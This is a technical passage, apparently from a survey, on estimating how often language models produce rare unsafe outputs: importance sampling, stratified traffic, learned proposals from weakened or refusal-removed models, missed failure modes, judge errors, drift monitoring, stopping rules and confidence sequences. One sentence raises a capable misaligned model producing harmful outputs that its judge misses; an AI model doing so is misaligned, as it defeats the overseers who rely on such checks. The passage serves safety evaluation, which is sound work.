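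Errors of this size are likely for rare kinds of prompts, where they matter most. If a kind of prompt makes up one in a million, there is a 90% chance that the 100,000 prompts used to fit a model include none of that kind. Estimating the ratio directly, by training a classifier to distinguish traffic from the proposal's prompts, has the same weakness. Wu and Hilton suggest defining the distribution of prompts as the output of a separate generative model. The ratios are then exact, but the estimate applies to that model's prompts rather than those of real users.

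The alternative mentioned earlier, drawing prompts from the traffic and using a proposal only for the responses, avoids this bias. But its variance has a part that no proposal for the responses can reduce. Even if the evaluator learned the elicitation probability e of each sampled prompt exactly, the relative variance would be the variance of e across prompts, divided by μ². The table shows three kinds of traffic, each with μ = 10⁻⁶.

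| Traffic | Lowest relative variance | Prompts for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has e = 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1 |
| One prompt in 1,000 has e = 10⁻³, the rest 0 | 999 | 100,000 |
| One prompt in a million has e = 1, the rest 0 | about 1 million | 100 million |

The last row is no better than plain sampling. Real traffic probably lies between the extremes, since rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues handle this intermediate case with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest observed values to unobserved ones. In their tests, it accurately predicted the average and worst-case harm on new requests. The prediction depends on the new requests coming from a similar source, so a change in the traffic could invalidate it.

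The evaluator can also divide the traffic into strata, groups whose shares of the traffic are known. A filter that needs little compute could label every incoming prompt as suspicious or ordinary, which would give the shares almost exactly. The evaluator then estimates the rate of unsafe outputs in each stratum and averages the rates, weighted by the shares. Suppose that 0.1% of prompts are suspicious, with an average elicitation probability of 9 × 10⁻⁴, and that the average for the rest is 10⁻⁷. Then μ is 10⁻⁶, and 90% of the risk comes from the suspicious prompts.

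With one response per prompt, sampled directly from the model, the variance is lowest when each stratum's share of the sample is proportional to its traffic share times the square root of its rate of unsafe outputs. Only about 9% of the sample should then be suspicious prompts, because the ordinary prompts make up 99.9% of the traffic and still carry a tenth of the risk. This allocation reduces the relative variance from a million to 120,000, so a 10% relative error takes 12 million responses instead of 100 million. Sampling the responses from a proposal distribution within each stratum can reduce that number further.

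Strata also help when the traffic changes. If the share of suspicious prompts doubles, the evaluator can recompute the overall risk from the new shares without running the model again. This assumes that the rate of unsafe outputs within each stratum has not changed, which is doubtful if users have found a new jailbreak.

Uesato and colleagues replace the strata with a continuous score f(x), a prediction of how likely the agent is to fail in situation x. They draw situations from the target distribution and accept each with probability f(x)^α, where α is a setting usually near one half. Only the accepted ones go to the agent. The proposal is then

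q(x) = p(x) f(x)^α / Z,

where Z is the average acceptance probability. The weight is p(x)/q(x) = Z/f(x)^α, from which the unknown p(x) has cancelled. The evaluator estimates Z by scoring a separate, much larger batch of situations without running the agent. The estimate of μ remains unbiased because the two batches are independent. The score must never be zero where the agent can fail.

The same procedure would work for prompts. It reduces the number of responses the evaluator has to generate and judge, but not the number of prompts needed to find the dangerous ones. If only one prompt in a million is dangerous, the evaluator must still collect and score many millions of them.

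### Learning from earlier, weaker agents

A good agent fails too rarely to provide enough data for learning the score f. Uesato and colleagues trained humanoid agents for just under 300,000 episodes, after which the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. They therefore learned f from earlier stages of training, when the agents failed more often. They trained a predictor to predict whether an episode would end in failure, given the starting situation, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. The predictor used the last 150,000 training episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, so it required no new episodes.

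A predictor trained on earlier, weaker agents can guide sampling for the final agent if they fail in related ways. Suppose the failure probability on input x is g(x) times a factor that depends only on the agent. An agent that fails a thousand times as often then provides a thousand times as many failures to learn g from, for the same number of runs. The factor remains uncertain, but it doesn't affect the proposal distribution because it multiplies all scores equally. If the final agent has a failure that earlier agents never showed, the predictor will probably give low scores to the inputs that cause it.

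Uesato and colleagues tested how well the predictor helped them find a single failure and estimate the failure probability. To find a failure, they used it to score 1,000 random situations for driving, or 10,000 for the humanoid, and ran the agent on the highest-scoring one. To test probability estimation, they counted the episodes needed for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true value 95% of the time.

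| Task | Plain sampling | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a driving failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 198 times |
| Finding a humanoid failure (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimating the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimating the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The gain is much smaller for estimation because a search can stop at the easiest failure, but an estimate has to cover all of them. The reference values came from 5 million plain episodes for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, so the results are good evidence that the predictor covered these agents' failures. However, both simulators have simple starting conditions. A track in the driving test is a list of 12 numbers, and a prompt can take far more forms.

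Another test compared 50 checkpoints of a humanoid agent. After the full evaluation budget, plain sampling had found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The estimator with the learned predictor selected a checkpoint more than three times as reliable as the one plain sampling chose. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, and the last checkpoint was not the safest. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the failure rate estimated for one checkpoint is an upper limit for the next.

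The methods for language models rely on a similar assumption. They sample from an artificially weakened version of the tested model, made by steering it or removing its refusal direction. This version is a good proposal only if its unsafe outputs resemble those of the original. Checkpoints from before safety training could also serve as proposals. They would produce harmful answers more often, but they would lack any failures that the safety training introduced.

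### Keeping up with a moving target

An outdated proposal raises the variance but does not bias the estimate, provided it still covers the event. Sampling from a mixture of the old proposal and a new one limits the increase, as it does after a bad update. For the checkpoint where only A was suppressed, an updated proposal that hits the event half the time, with A and B in their new proportions, would draw A with probability 0.045 and B with probability 0.455. An equal mixture of the two proposals has a relative variance of about 2.3 for either checkpoint, so it requires 230 samples for a 10% error, compared with 100 for the right proposal and 1,550 for the outdated one.

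To learn a new proposal after the target changes, the sampler must discard or down-weight old data. The updates that Delyon and Portier analyse minimise an objective summed over all past samples. This is sensible for a fixed target, but if the target moves, a long history under the old model outweighs a short one under the new. Delyon and Portier object to fitting only the latest round because it discards most of the computation, but after a large change much of that computation describes the old model. Wu and Hilton's gradient method is a compromise that multiplies the influence of each batch by 0.9 at every update, so its memory is about ten batches long.

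The same compromise applies to the estimate of today's risk. Suppose the evaluator averages the last W contributions while μ_t changes steadily by a fraction g of its value per draw. The average lags behind by about gW/2 in relative terms. If v is the relative variance of one contribution, the squared relative error is

g²W²/4 + v/W,

which is smallest at W = (2v/g²)^(1/3). The table assumes a risk near 10⁻⁴ that changes by 10% every 10,000 draws.

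| Relative variance v | Best window W | Error from the lag | Sampling error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (plain sampling) | 58,000 draws | 29% | 41% | 51% |
| 10 (good proposal) | 5,800 draws | 2.9% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

A good proposal thus reduces the lag as well as the noise, because the evaluator can use a shorter window. However, the gain is smaller than for a fixed target. The combined error falls with the cube root of v, so reducing the variance a thousandfold reduces the error only tenfold. With a fixed target and the same number of draws, the error would fall by a factor of about 32.

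### Monitoring a deployed model

After release, the evaluator usually needs a warning when the risk rises more than a precise estimate of the risk. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, define the running risk as the average expected loss over all inputs so far. They compute an upper limit for the risk under the original conditions and, as data arrive, a lower limit for the running risk. Their method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The limits hold simultaneously at all times, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a preset level even if the evaluator checks after every input.

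A harmless change in the inputs should not set off this alarm, because the method tracks the loss rather than the inputs. The tolerance can also be relative, such as a doubling of the original risk. A relative tolerance makes more sense for rare events, because an absolute tolerance of one percentage point would be ten thousand times a μ of 10⁻⁶.

The running risk reacts slowly after a long quiet period. Suppose the risk is 1 × 10⁻⁴ for 90 days and then jumps to 4 × 10⁻⁴, with an alarm level of 2 × 10⁻⁴. With equal traffic every day, the running risk takes another 45 days to reach the alarm level, even if the evaluator knows the running risk exactly. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a way to start a new test at every time step and sound the alarm when any of them does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) addresses detecting the change itself and finds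 that the expected delay is longer for smaller increases in risk.

Later work has extended the approach. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) monitors the current risk instead of the running average. It accumulates evidence that the risk has exceeded its limit, much as a gambler betting on that outcome would accumulate winnings. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) covers models that keep adapting to their inputs after deployment. It needs no human labels, but it relies on assumptions about the errors of the model that supplies labels instead.

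In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a few human labels with many labels from a model. At each step they average the loss under the model's labels and correct it by the difference between human and model labels on the cases that have both. A factor η determines how much the estimate relies on the model's labels. The estimate is unbiased however poor the labelling model, provided that η depends only on earlier data, as a proposal must. They choose η using the last 60 steps so that it can adapt to a change.

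In the language model test, a small model answered exam and common-sense questions, and harder questions entered the stream at step 200. Each step had one human-labelled answer and 15 without human labels. The running risk passed its limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, which used only the human labels, at about step 530. Better labelling models shortened the delay, but even with GPT-4.1 the alarm came at about step 450, roughly 170 steps after the risk passed its limit.

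Rare unsafe outputs are much harder to monitor than wrong answers to exam questions, which are common. If the judge checks a million outputs a day and μ is 10⁻⁶, it flags one true event a day on average. If the evaluator sounds the alarm on any day with four or more, there will be a false alarm about every 53 days, and if the risk quadruples, the alarm will still have only a 57% chance of sounding on any one day. One human label per step would hardly ever fall on an unsafe output, so the correction of Zhang and colleagues would be useful only if it concentrated its labels on flagged outputs, with known sampling probabilities.

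Sampling from a deliberately unsafe proposal model could make monitoring more sensitive, but a company cannot serve that model's answers to its users. The evaluator would have to take a random sample of each day's prompts, generate responses from the proposal offline and weight them using the current model's probabilities. For later turns of a conversation, the prompt is the logged text so far, so the estimate covers the next response to conversations users really had.

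## How a learned proposal misses failures, and how to check for it

As the first section showed, an unbiased estimate can still be too low in most runs. The error can be much larger when the proposal has learned to produce one kind of unsafe output but almost never produces another, called a missed mode. The usual measures of accuracy don't reveal this problem because they are calculated only from the sampled outputs.

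### A stable estimate that is ten times too low

Suppose a model can fail in two ways. Output A complies with a harmful request at once and has probability 10⁻⁵. Output B refuses first, then complies, and has probability 9 × 10⁻⁵, so the total failure probability μ is 10⁻⁴. The evaluator's proposal suppresses refusals, so it draws A half the time and B once in a million samples. The weight of A is 10⁻⁵/0.5 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the weight of B is 9 × 10⁻⁵/10⁻⁶ = 90.

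In 99.9% of runs of 1,000 samples, B never appears. About 500 samples are A, and the estimate is close to 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the true value. In the other 0.1% of runs, B usually appears once and adds 90/1,000, so the estimate is about 0.09, or 900 times too high. The average over all runs is still the true value, 10⁻⁴.

An evaluator who sees an ordinary run has no reason to doubt it. Half of the samples hit the event and all the hits have the same weight, so the effective sample size within the event equals the number of hits, the highest it can be. The relative variance computed from the samples is about 1, which implies a relative error of 3%. But the true relative variance is 810,000, about 81 times that of plain sampling.

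Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to adjust their training, but warn that it does not guarantee coverage. In the ordinary runs here, the ratio of effective sample size to number of hits is 1, but its true value for this proposal is about 1 in 400,000. Further training may widen the gap, because an update that makes some failures more common can make undiscovered ones rarer.

### Underestimates in vehicle safety tests

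Engineers who test self-driving cars face the same problem. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove that it occurs even in a very simple case. Suppose X is a standard normal variable and the event is that X is at least γ or at most −kγ, with k between 0 and 3. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on γ, so it covers only the upper side well. As γ grows, the true relative variance grows exponentially. If the number of samples grows more slowly than that, the estimate settles near the probability that X is at least γ, and the relative variance computed from the samples stays modest.

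For example, with γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the estimate would be about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true value of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. The proposal reaches the other side about once in 70 trillion draws. In a longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) describe the result as making the event look smaller than it is.

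One two-dimensional test has an event with two separate most likely points and probabilities as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two points, so its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Using a mixture of two normal distributions fixed this, but an evaluator doesn't usually know how many parts the event has.

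Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper limit on μ instead. They assume that if a situation is unsafe, any situation at least as extreme in every respect is also unsafe. Conversely, every sample that turns out safe shows that all less extreme situations are safe. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample situations with any rare-event method and record which are safe. Together, the safe samples mark out a region that is certainly safe.
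2. Train a neural network to separate safe from unsafe situations, then adjust its threshold until everything it classifies as safe lies inside that region. What remains contains the whole event and some harmless situations.
3. Search the remaining region for all its locally most likely points, build a proposal with one component for each, and estimate the region's probability.

If the network is poor, the result is too high on average, but it does not omit part of the event without warning. In the two-dimensional test, the limits held in every setting, even though the training samples came from the cross-entropy run that had missed half the event.

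The larger test simulated an autonomous car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the driver's acceleration. The true crash probability was unknown, but the single-normal method and a splitting method gave stable estimates that were lower than those of two more flexible methods. The flexible methods could also miss crashes but were not expected to overestimate the crash probability, so Arief and colleagues infer that the stable estimates were too low. Their method needed about 1,000 simulations and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain sampling.

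*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) argues that an upper limit alone has limited practical use, and offers a method that estimates the probability itself. For a safety decision, though, a limit that is somewhat too high is much less dangerous than an estimate that is ten times too low. The bigger obstacle for language models is the assumption that anything more extreme than an unsafe case is also unsafe. A driver's braking can be ordered by how hard it is, but text has no comparable ordering.

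### The defensive mixture

A simpler precaution for text is to draw a fixed share α of the outputs from the tested model itself and the rest from the learned proposal. The probability of drawing x is then αp(x) + (1 − α)q(x), which is at least αp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/α. Angell and colleagues trace such mixtures to a 1988 thesis by Hesterberg and a 2000 paper by Owen and Zhou. The table shows the effect of a 10% share in the example with A and B.

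| Sampling method | Weight of B | Runs of 1,000 samples that include B | Estimate if B appears once | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned proposal | 90 | 0.1% | 0.09 | 810,000 |
| Learned proposal with a 10% defensive share | 9.1 | 1% | 0.009 | 82,000 |
| Plain sampling | 1 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 10,000 |

The mixture limits the damage from missing mode B, but 99% of runs still contain no samples from B and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁵. To have a 95% chance of seeing B, the evaluator would have to draw about 300,000 samples from the mixture or 33,000 from the tested model alone.

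Drawing 10% of the samples by plain sampling raises the average squared contribution by at most 11% compared with using a good learned proposal alone. If the learned proposal is bad, this mixture needs at most about ten times as many samples as plain sampling, whereas the learned proposal alone has no such limit.

The evaluator has to choose between the two models once per output, before the first token. Angell and colleagues instead mix the models token by token, which means an output's weight can reach α⁻ᵀ over T tokens. Suppose B opens with a ten-token refusal that the steered model practically never writes. With α = 0.1, token-by-token mixing can give B a weight of 10¹⁰, while choosing once per output keeps the weight at 10 or less.

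The evaluator must compute every sample's weight from the mixture, whichever model produced the sample. If the evaluator instead used the learned proposal's probability to weight outputs drawn from that proposal, B would keep its weight of 90 in those draws. The mixture weight needs no extra computation, because the evaluator has to score every output under both models anyway.

### Checks that use the samples

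Repeating the estimate with the same proposal does little to reveal missed failures. In the example, there is a 99% chance that ten runs of 1,000 samples all miss B and agree to within a few percent. Training several proposals from different starting points, with different surrogates or steering examples, is more informative. If their estimates disagree by more than their error bars, at least one proposal has a problem, probably one that gave a low estimate. But agreement means little if all the proposals miss the same failures, for example because their surrogates reward only immediate compliance.

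Yang and colleagues show that agreement can mislead in other methods too. They tested a Markov chain method that repeatedly changes an output and favours outputs with a high surrogate score. The standard Gelman–Rubin diagnostic compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain. Chains can pass it without ever reaching the event, because they have all explored the same region. For three events with probabilities between 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, the method evaluated 128,000 outputs per event and found no hits.

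A sharper test works only on failures that someone has already found, through red-teaming, user reports or another proposal. The evaluator computes the weights of these outputs, which requires no new samples. If someone had reported output B, its weight of 90 would stand out against the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵. Its probability under the tested model, 9 × 10⁻⁵, would also exceed the estimate for the entire event, which is impossible if the estimate is right. For long outputs, a single output's probability is too small for the second comparison, but a huge weight is still a warning sign.

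Another diagnostic is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights among the unsafe outputs and estimate its shape parameter, which measures how slowly the tail falls. A value above 0.5 implies infinite variance under the fitted distribution, and a common rule of thumb is to consider the importance sampling estimate unreliable when the value is above about 0.7. This can detect weights that spread out gradually, as they do when small errors accumulate over a long output, but it can't detect a separate mode that the proposal has missed. In the example, the hits all have a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so there is no tail to fit until B appears.

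The evaluator can also check whether the weights of all samples, harmless ones included, average 1:

Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1.

A large discrepancy can reveal a wrong temperature or a mistake in the probability calculation, but the effect of a missed mode is far too small to detect. Leaving out B lowers the expected average by 0.00009, while random variation alone moves the average of 1,000 weights by about 3%. The shortfall would equal one standard error only after more than 100 million samples. The check also fails for an excellent proposal that hardly ever draws harmless outputs, because its weights average close to μ instead of 1.

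### Checks against known probabilities

Plain sampling can test the proposal if the event is common enough. In the example, 100,000 plain samples would produce about ten unsafe outputs, but only about one if the estimate of 10⁻⁵ were right. For a rarer event, the evaluator can first test the proposal on an easier version of the problem, such as one with a lower harm threshold, a reworded prompt or a weaker checkpoint. Success on the easier version is encouraging, but a proposal that covers the common failures can still miss the rare ones.

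An evaluator can precisely estimate the probabilities of some rare events, such as the single-token events of Yang and colleagues. They calculate reference values by adding up the token's probability at each position until it first appears. The sum is right on average because a token can appear for the first time at only one position. An evaluator can calculate these values for every token in the vocabulary from the next-token distributions saved from one set of outputs.

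This becomes less precise as the event gets more complex. If an event requires three tokens, an output contributes only once it contains two of them. With 512,000 outputs, the relative error was 7% for an ordered event of probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ and 9% for an any-order event of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. This shortcut was not available for the profanity events, so Yang and colleagues had to count them. For ten-token outputs, the errors were 15% and 18% even though the probabilities were higher, close to 10⁻⁴.

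Before estimating the risk of an unsafe output, an evaluator can run the same code on a few token events of similar length and rarity. This tests the training method, the weights and the software together. It does not test whether the surrogate for the unsafe event covers every form of that event, and incomplete coverage is the most likely cause of a missed mode.

### Measuring the error

When the true probability is known, the evaluator can repeat the estimate many times and measure its error, but some measures of error can mislead. In the example, the true mean squared relative error for runs of 1,000 samples is about 810, compared with 10 for plain sampling. However, a test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of never including B, in which case the observed error is 0.81. The proposal would then appear twelve times better than plain sampling, although it is 81 times worse.

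Yang and colleagues saw this with a token whose probability was near 10⁻¹⁰. Of all the tokens in that comparison, its estimates were the worst, widely scattered and mostly too low, yet by mean squared error it showed the largest improvement over plain sampling. They therefore use the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of

|log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|

over repeated runs. A value of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero has an infinite error, so a method that often finds nothing cannot score well. In the example, the quantile log error is 1 whether or not the test happens to include B, because the typical estimate is a tenth of μ.

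This measure ignores the worst 5% of runs, and missing a mode that carries a fifth of the risk changes the error by only about 0.1. Parulekar and Liu also object to squared log error, a related measure, because an evaluator does not get the best expected score by reporting the expected probability. If μ is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁶, reporting 10⁻⁵ minimises the expected squared log error, although the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

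They propose a loss that rewards reporting the average and remains finite for an estimate of zero. For an estimate m it is

∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)⁻ᵃ dt, from t = μ to t = m,

where ε is a small constant and the exponent a controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. With a = 2 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low costs almost five times as much as one ten times too high. The choice changed the ranking of methods in their experiments. Their own splitting method was more accurate than the main alternative in two of three models when both kinds of error counted about equally, but the alternative, which tends to overestimate, could do better under a heavy penalty for underestimates.

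### Errors in the judge

The judge's false alarms inflate the measured rate and also distort what the proposal learns. If μ is 10⁻⁵ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, the ideal proposal for this judge would draw false alarms 99% of the time. A method that learns from flagged outputs will tend towards that proposal, so improving the learning can make it find more of the judge's mistakes.

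The judge's errors can also make the estimate jump. Suppose the proposal draws truly unsafe outputs half the time and ordinary harmless ones otherwise. The harmless outputs have a weight of about 2. In a run of 1,000 samples, there is a 39% chance that the judge wrongly flags at least one of them, and each false alarm adds 0.002 to the estimate, or 200 times μ. In the other 61% of runs, the estimate is close to the true μ, but only because the false alarms are now a mode that the samples missed.

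A flagged output with a very large weight may be a false alarm or the first sign of a real failure that the proposal misses, and someone has to read it to find out. The evaluator should decide beforehand which outputs people will read, for example all flagged outputs above a certain weight, and let the readers' verdicts replace the judge's. The estimate is then unbiased for the probability of the event that the judge and the readers define together.

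Reading flagged outputs does not reveal failures that the judge missed. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that a judge fails to detect. The checks on the weights cannot expose these outputs either.

### Truncation and disagreeing software

Top-p sampling, a common way to exclude unlikely tokens, draws only from the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a set share, such as 95%. In the earlier example of a model that starts with "Sorry" 99% of the time and "Sure" 1%, this rule removes "Sure", which led to 90% of the unsafe outputs. If the deployed model uses the same rule, the reduction in risk is real and p should reflect it. If only the evaluation uses it, the estimate misses those outputs.

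Truncation can also distort the weights of the outputs that remain. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) notes that with top-p sampling, the probabilities a program reports can differ from those it used to draw the tokens. If the kept tokens have a combined probability of 95% at each step, the program draws each of them about 5% more often than the untruncated probabilities imply. Using the untruncated values for q then makes the weight too large by a factor of 1/0.95 per token, or 169 over 100 tokens. The paper therefore recommends recording the distribution actually used.

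Even without truncation, two programs running the same model can compute different probabilities for the same token. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this closely because they often generate text with one program and compute its probabilities with another. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the average difference in token probability was small but that the largest could reach 1.0, which means one program gave a token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

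The size of the problem depends on the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports only small differences, consistent with rounding, in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Differences were far more extreme in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and the effect spreads through the later layers. In one such model, the average squared ratio of the two programs' token probabilities was more than 20, compared with 1 for perfect agreement. A few tokens with extreme ratios accounted for most of that average.

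The mismatch also grows with the length of the answer. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found this when scoring long answers to mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Switching to FP16, which stores numbers more precisely, made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removed it for Qwen3-8B by making the training and inference programs calculate in the same way, which gave identical probabilities for every token.

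Researchers who train models often cap the importance weights to keep training stable. An evaluator should not, because a cap lowers the estimate most where the proposal undersamples failures most. In the example with A and B, capping the weights at 10 would reduce the average estimate from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

It is better to compute p and q with the software that generates the text, and to measure any remaining disagreement between the probabilities from generation and scoring. The evaluator can use the tested model as its own proposal, record each output's probability during generation, and recompute it with the scoring program. Every output should then have a weight of exactly 1. If some long outputs have weights of 100, software errors of that size could dominate the estimate of a rare event.

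## When to stop and what interval to report

Even a correctly weighted average becomes biased if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. The proof that an adaptive estimate is unbiased assumes that the number of samples was fixed in advance, as do ordinary confidence intervals. But evaluators are often tempted to stop when they find a failure or when the estimate seems to have settled.

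### Stopping at a failure

Suppose μ is 0.001. The evaluator samples from the tested model until the first unsafe output appears, on sample N, and reports 1/N. The average report is

μ ln(1/μ)/(1 − μ) ≈ 6.9 × 10⁻³,

nearly seven times the true value. About one run in a hundred stops within ten samples and reports at least 0.1, and no run can report a value low enough to balance that. The martingale property still holds for the totals, since the expected number of events, 1, equals μ times the expected number of samples, 1,000. The bias comes from dividing by N, which is small whenever the event happens to come early.

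The classical fix is to sample until the k-th unsafe output, with k at least 2 and chosen in advance, and to report (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the total number of samples. The formula leaves the last sample out of both counts because it is always unsafe, and the resulting estimate averages exactly μ. For a rare event, the relative error is about 1/√(k − 2), so a 10% error requires k = 102. The evaluator doesn't have to guess μ, but the number of samples isn't fixed in advance, and for k = 102 it averages 102/μ.

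The (k − 1)/(N − 1) correction also works with a frozen proposal if the evaluator multiplies it by the average weight of the k unsafe outputs. The fraction estimates how often the proposal produces an unsafe output. The weight of an unsafe output does not depend on how many draws it took to find, so the product is unbiased. This independence no longer holds if the proposal changes between draws.

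### Stopping when the estimate looks precise

A more common rule is to stop when the estimated relative error falls below, say, 10%. With importance sampling, this rule tends to make the estimate too low. In the earlier example of a missed mode, the proposal drew output A half the time, with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵. It drew output B, which accounts for nine-tenths of the risk, once in a million samples, with a weight of 90.

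Until B appears, the estimated relative variance is about 1, so nearly every run stops after about 100 samples and reports 10⁻⁵. If B appears in the first 100 samples, the estimated error jumps to about 100%, and the run continues until B has appeared about a hundred times, when the estimate is close to the true 10⁻⁴. The average report is therefore about 10⁻⁵, a tenth of μ. With a fixed 100 samples, one run in 10,000 would report about 0.9, and these rare overestimates would bring the average up to μ, but the stopping rule prevents them by extending those runs.

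Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this problem is general. For any tolerance, a test based on the estimated variance will probably indicate convergence by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, whatever the target, the proposal and the quantity of interest. The sample size actually needed can be exponentially larger, so a small estimated variance is necessary for convergence but not sufficient.

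Stopping at a chosen effective sample size is no safer. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) points out that almost all measures of an importance sampler's quality depend only on the weights, not on the quantity being estimated. An evaluator who samples from the tested model gets weights of 1 and an effective sample size of 1,000 after 1,000 samples, even if none of the outputs is unsafe.

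The simplest safe rule is a preset budget, such as the 1,000 samples per query that Angell and colleagues drew from their frozen proposal. The evaluator can use the relative variance of the learning samples to help set the budget. If the error turns out larger than planned, the evaluator should report it as it is, because drawing more samples only after a disappointing result brings the bias back.

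### Choosing among runs and proposals

Choosing the run with the smallest estimated variance causes a similar bias. Suppose a better proposal still draws A half the time but draws B twice in 1,000 samples on average, each time with a weight of 0.045. A run of 1,000 samples has a 14% chance of missing B and reporting about 10⁻⁵. If the evaluator makes ten runs and reports the one with the smallest estimated variance, that chance rises to 77%, because runs that miss B have a much smaller estimated variance than runs that draw it. Averaging all ten runs would give an unbiased estimate with a relative error of about 20%.

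The same selection favours bad proposals over good ones. Yang and colleagues warn that samples from a proposal understate the spread of its weights most when its coverage is worst. The evaluator can avoid bias by choosing a proposal with one set of samples and estimating from another, but the chosen proposal may still miss failures. Sampling from an equal mixture of all k candidates is often better. An output's weight is then at most k times its smallest weight under any candidate, so one good candidate is enough to cover it.

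The highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Suppose 25 rewordings of a request all have the same true probability of a harmful answer, and each estimate has a relative error of 30%. The highest of the 25 estimates will be about 60% too high on average. An evaluator who wants to report the worst rewording should estimate its probability again from new samples.

### Intervals that allow repeated looks

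An evaluator who wants to check results as they come in and stop at any time needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single sample size chosen in advance. In *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021) simulated an analyst who checks a 90% interval repeatedly as the sample grows to 10,000. The chance that the ordinary interval had missed the true value at least once started at 10% and grew quickly, while the same chance for the confidence sequence never exceeded 10%.

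Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI systems. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds confidence sequences for a model's benchmark score and uses other models' past answers to choose the next question. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) develops related tests for audits in which earlier results guide the choice of later cases.

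Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build the intervals from an imaginary gamble. To test whether μ could be as high as m, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that it is lower. Each contribution c (the weight times the verdict) multiplies the wealth by

1 + b(m − c),

where the gambler chooses the stake b from the history before the draw. If μ equals m, the expected factor is 1, and the gambler cannot expect to gain. By a result called Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The evaluator can therefore rule out any m for which the wealth reaches 20, at whatever moment that happens. The upper limit is the smallest m ruled out.

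With plain sampling, m = 0.01 and b = 1, every harmless output raises the wealth by 1%, and 302 harmless outputs in a row bring it above 20. An interval for a preset sample size would need 299, so being able to look at any time adds only three outputs here. But one unsafe output removes 99% of the wealth, and recovering it takes another 463 harmless outputs. Spreading the initial wealth over several stakes limits such losses.

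Ville's inequality applies only if the wealth never becomes negative. For an upper limit, the evaluator must therefore know the largest possible contribution, M, and keep b at or below 1/M. M must be known before sampling, so the evaluator cannot substitute the largest weight seen so far. A lower limit doesn't require M, because the gambler bets on large contributions and the worst possible contribution is zero.

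*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) applied this kind of betting to weighted samples, and Waudby-Smith and colleagues extended it in 2022 to proposals that depend on the history. They also use a "mirroring trick" to get an upper limit on μ without a cap. They apply the weights to the outputs outside the event, find a lower limit for 1 − μ, and subtract that limit from 1.

This works poorly for rare events. If the proposal produces the event half the time, harmless outputs have weights of about 2 and unsafe ones contribute zero. Even with the best constant stake, the upper limit after 1,000 samples is typically about 0.08, compared with 0.003 for plain sampling that observes no event. Subtracting a prediction of each verdict can reduce the variance, but for text this in practice requires capping the weights again.

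### The asymptotic version

The asymptotic confidence sequence of Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues needs no cap. After n samples with average μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂, the interval is

μ̂ ± σ̂ √( (2(nρ² + 1)/(n²ρ²)) ln(√(nρ² + 1)/α) ),

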